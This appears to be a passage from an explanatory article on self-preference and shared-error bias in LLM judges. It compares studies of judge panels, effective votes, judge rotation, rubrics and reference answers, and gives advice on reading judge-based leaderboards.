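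The experiment compares models by family rather than by CAPA, which requires multiple-choice questions. So it can't test the new part of Goel's claim, that a judge would also favor an unrelated model that makes similar mistakes. The result for style doesn't count against that claim either, since two models can write alike and make different mistakes.

### Conflicting results from newer models

Two studies of more recent models reach opposite conclusions about self-preference when judges don't know which model produced what. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in writing style, the study had each model repeatedly pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences instead of writing its own. All ten models then rated the selections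 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than the other models' selections. After Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the advantage was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same ratings. Such a judge can appear to favor itself if its own selections are weak, because it rates them higher than more discriminating judges do.

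Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found clear self-preference in medicine. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Like Awuni's group, they held the answer fixed and varied the judge:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

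All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32.

Poor judging could explain the smallest effects. If a judge ranked eight answers at random, its own answer would rank 4.5 on average. For a model whose answers the others rank seventh, that would look like 2.5 places of self-preference. The two Qwen models had the lowest-ranked answers, so even a little randomness could account for their bias. Randomness can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's bias, because Sol's answers had an average rank of 4.30, already close to the 4.5 that random ranking would give.

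The results most likely conflict because the judges were grading different kinds of material. The medical answers were full texts in each model's own wording, with its own claims about treatment, so familiarity and shared error could both raise a judge's opinion of them. In the story task, every model chose from the same sentences and no choice was factually wrong, which left little room for either effect. Chae and colleagues argue that their result counts against familiarity, because each model had a characteristic pattern of choices that should have been familiar to it. But Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable the text was, which is different from how familiar a combination of someone else's sentences is.

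Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning. Shared beliefs about medicine would explain their results equally well. A model that recommends the wrong drug will probably also rank that recommendation highly as a judge. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show how often a judge favored its own answer because it shared the mistake or because the answer was better.

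Labels also had different effects in the two studies. Chae and colleagues told judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The first label raised ratings by 0.43 points compared with the second, whoever had made the selection. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. This may be because a judge that sees eight model names doesn't necessarily know which one is its own, whereas Chae and colleagues' judges were told directly. The models' reputations may also affect the ranking. Telling a judge that a text is its own can therefore change the score, but the medical judges favored their own answers without being told.

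## What does this mean for leaderboards and panels of judges?

AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, two popular leaderboards, rank chat models with an LLM judge. Each model answers a fixed set of prompts, the judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, and the model's score depends on how often its answers win. AlpacaEval 2.0 also adjusts the win rates for answer length, because many judges prefer longer answers.

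Goel and colleagues point out that such leaderboards try to avoid self-preference by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Candidates that resemble the judge still keep their advantage. In the earlier example of a judge that accepts only answers matching its own, two equally accurate candidates scored 75 and 60. Neither was the judge, so leaving the judge out would not change their scores. This advantage can change the order of the ranking only when some candidates resemble the judge more than others do.

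### How large is the effect compared with the gaps on a leaderboard?

Awuni and colleagues measured a family preference of 6.7 percentage points and compared it with the gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of an AlpacaEval 2.0 ranking. The preference was larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points.

The 6.7 points come from comparing different judges' scores for the same candidate, but a leaderboard compares different candidates under one judge. The earlier algebra implies that a single judge's preference also shifts the gap between its own family and other models by 6.7 points on average.

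This only compares sizes. Awuni's group did not re-rank AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge and different candidates. If two models ranked next to each other are equally unrelated to the judge, the judge's preference for its own family may not affect their order.

The researchers also found that changing the makeup of a panel balanced across the four families changed 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes. Some of these changes may be noise, since the judges picked a different winner in 55.4 percent of pairs when the two answers swapped places. The study counted those pairs as ties.

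Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, show how much a ranking can depend on the judge. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. Each model then graded all the answers from 1 to 10. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen was last in the combined ranking but tied for first under its own grading. That tie is weak evidence of self-preference, because Qwen barely distinguished between the models, giving all five between 7.87 and 8.02 points. By contrast, Claude's scores ranged from 5.99 for Qwen to 8.68 for Gemini.

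### Are models different enough to form a panel?

To reduce this favoritism, a leaderboard can have models from several developers grade every answer, then average their scores or take a majority vote. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different families for medical evaluations. If each judge favors only models from its own family, a balanced panel should cancel much of the favoritism. But if all the judges share a misconception, they will all overrate the candidates that repeat it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) makes the same point about averaging several judges.

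Goel and colleagues found signs that this problem grows as models improve. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy, then calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend also held within individual subjects and was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

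CAPA's sensitivity to confidence could account for part of this trend, particularly among instruction-tuned models. But Kim and colleagues used only final answers, so the link they found between accuracy and shared wrong answers doesn't depend on confidence. It held among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on HELM, even after they accounted for shared developers, and was strongest when both models were accurate. Mistakes in the answer keys could contribute, because when a key is wrong, two good models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error.

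Goel's 130 models date from 2024 or earlier. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a somewhat newer panel of nine judges from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Each dataset had labels from 100 people per item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

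Kohli marked each judge as right or wrong on 1,000 items from each dataset and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics turns the average correlation, φ, into a number of effective votes for a panel of k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges provide nine effective votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), but only one if they always make the same errors (φ = 1). On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. It had 2.35 and 2.48 on the other two datasets. The table shows why adding more judges hardly helps.

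| Judges | Effective votes if φ = 0 | If φ = 0.2 | If φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

If the nine judges' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 94 percent of the MNLI items. The panel was actually right on 72.0 percent, barely more than its best member, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8 percent. On SNLI and AlphaNLI, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges gave the same label on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

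Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Cutting the panel from nine judges to seven would have given 2.09 if the correlation had stayed the same, so the remaining judges' errors were more alike. Kohli attributes this to the best judges failing on the same hard items. But the two removed judges were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the judges kept from the same families, so this is weak evidence that better judges make more similar mistakes.

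Some of the shared errors may be legitimate differences of opinion, since people often disagree about the sentences in these datasets. But that can't explain all of them, because the panel had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers and the correct choice is fixed. Kohli also estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human panels, but this comparison favors people because the simulated panels drew labels at random from the same 100 people whose majority defined the correct answer.

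A panel can still be better than picking one judge without knowing which is best. Kohli notes that earlier research found that panels beat the average judge, and that identifying the best judge requires correct labels. The experiment shows that agreement among judges is weak confirmation. It doesn't show how wrong a panel's ranking would be, because it measured errors on individual items and didn't test whether the judges favored the same candidates.

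### Rotating judges, hiding names and using rubrics

Panels need many judge calls because every judge has to grade every answer. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges instead. If a candidate writes five answers to each question, each of five judges grades one, which takes no more judge calls than having one judge grade all five.

They tested this by repeatedly sampling from their MT-Bench results and checking whether the top model matched the full panel's choice. It differed 51 percent of the time with a single judge and 20 percent with rotation. When all five judges graded the same answer, it differed 27 percent of the time, because the budget then covered only one answer per question.

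Rotation stops a leaderboard's scores from depending on the choice of a single judge, but keeps any bias the judges share. Suppose three judges overrate a candidate by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 points. The error with one judge could be any of these, while the error with rotation averages 0.5 points, the same as with the full panel. The 20 percent figure therefore measures disagreement with the panel, which may itself be wrong.

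Hiding the candidates' names removes only the effect of the names themselves. The medical judges tested by Ansari and colleagues favored their own answers even without names. A rubric, which lists grading criteria but doesn't specify the right drug, didn't prevent this.

Soumik tested several ways to reduce bias in pairwise grading. The most effective method combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and ran each comparison in both orders. Agreement with human raters rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small and not statistically significant.

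These methods can make a judge more careful, and running both orders removes a simple preference for the first answer. They give the judge no new facts, so they are less likely to correct a misconception. Reasoning can also make a panel's errors more alike. When Kohli had the nine judges reason before answering, the average correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

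Giving the judge a correct reference answer addresses shared error more directly, because the judge no longer has to know the answer itself. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Human analysts marked each answer right or wrong, and LLM judges then picked the correct answer from pairs. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is complete agreement).

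| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own answers helped as references when they were right, but they were wrong references for the questions it had answered incorrectly. Human-written references made GPT-4o almost as reliable on the questions it had answered incorrectly as on the rest. They also narrowed the gap between how often judges accepted their own wrong answers and how often they accepted other models'. GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written references once people had checked them. Checking matters because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent.

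Chandak and colleagues call this method answer matching, because the judge only checks whether an answer means the same as the reference. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, recent models with references agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. When leading models graded without references, more than 80 percent of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct. The researchers saw no sign of self-preference in answer matching, and candidate rankings stayed much the same whichever of three models did the matching.

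Judges don't always follow the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by them. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. Like other judges, it most often failed by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did much better than the standard version.

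This test is harsher than normal grading, because the judges were often right to doubt the reference. Lee and colleagues also looked at questions where a judge's own answer disagreed with the original reference. On those questions, judges graded about as accurately with the original reference as with one that matched their own answer. This suggests that judges can often accept a correction, at least on questions where their own knowledge is weak.

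The larger limitation is that many tasks have no single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of the questions because they were unclear without their options or had several valid answers. They don't recommend answer matching for translation, summaries or computer code. If a reference leaves out some valid answers, judges may mark those answers wrong, and a panel using the same reference will repeat the error. Answer matching is the most effective remedy for shared error, but it is hardest to use on the open-ended prompts for which leaderboards most need a judge.

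### How to read a judge-based ranking

The first things to check are which model did the judging and whether the ranking includes close relatives of that model. If a relative leads an unrelated model by only one or two points, that is weak evidence that the relative is better. The 6.7-point family preference is a reason for caution, but it shouldn't be subtracted from a relative's score, because it varies between families and comes from a different set of models.

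A judge weaker than the candidates can also hide real progress at the top of a leaderboard by underrating more accurate models. Kim and colleagues recommend checking the error rate for each pair of judge and candidate against known correct answers. This takes less work than labeling everything by hand, but Kohli cites a proof that when the judge is no more capable than the candidate, no statistical correction can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

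If a leaderboard uses a panel, the judges' separate rankings are more informative than the average alone. Readers can use them to check whether the leading model stays first without the judges from its own family. If it does, family preference is a less likely explanation for its lead, though all the judges could still share an error.

Goel and colleagues want leaderboards to report similarity alongside scores and release each model's answers to individual questions. Readers could then see whether highly ranked models are also unusually similar to the judge. Reporting similarity wouldn't correct the ranking, and high similarity alone wouldn't prove that the judge was biased. A leaderboard of open-ended prompts would also need a separate multiple-choice test to calculate CAPA.

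The bias matters least when the gaps between models' scores are large. Zhu and colleagues also tested their five models on MindEval, which simulates mental health support sessions and scores them from 1 to 5. All five judges, including Llama and Qwen themselves, ranked Llama fourth and Qwen last. Among the top three, where several gaps were small, the Qwen judge ranked Claude third while the other four ranked it first.

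The bias toward similar models also matters less when answers are easy to check. A program can grade many math problems without an LLM judge. For short factual questions, a capable judge with a verified reference answer is much less likely to reward a mistake it would make itself.
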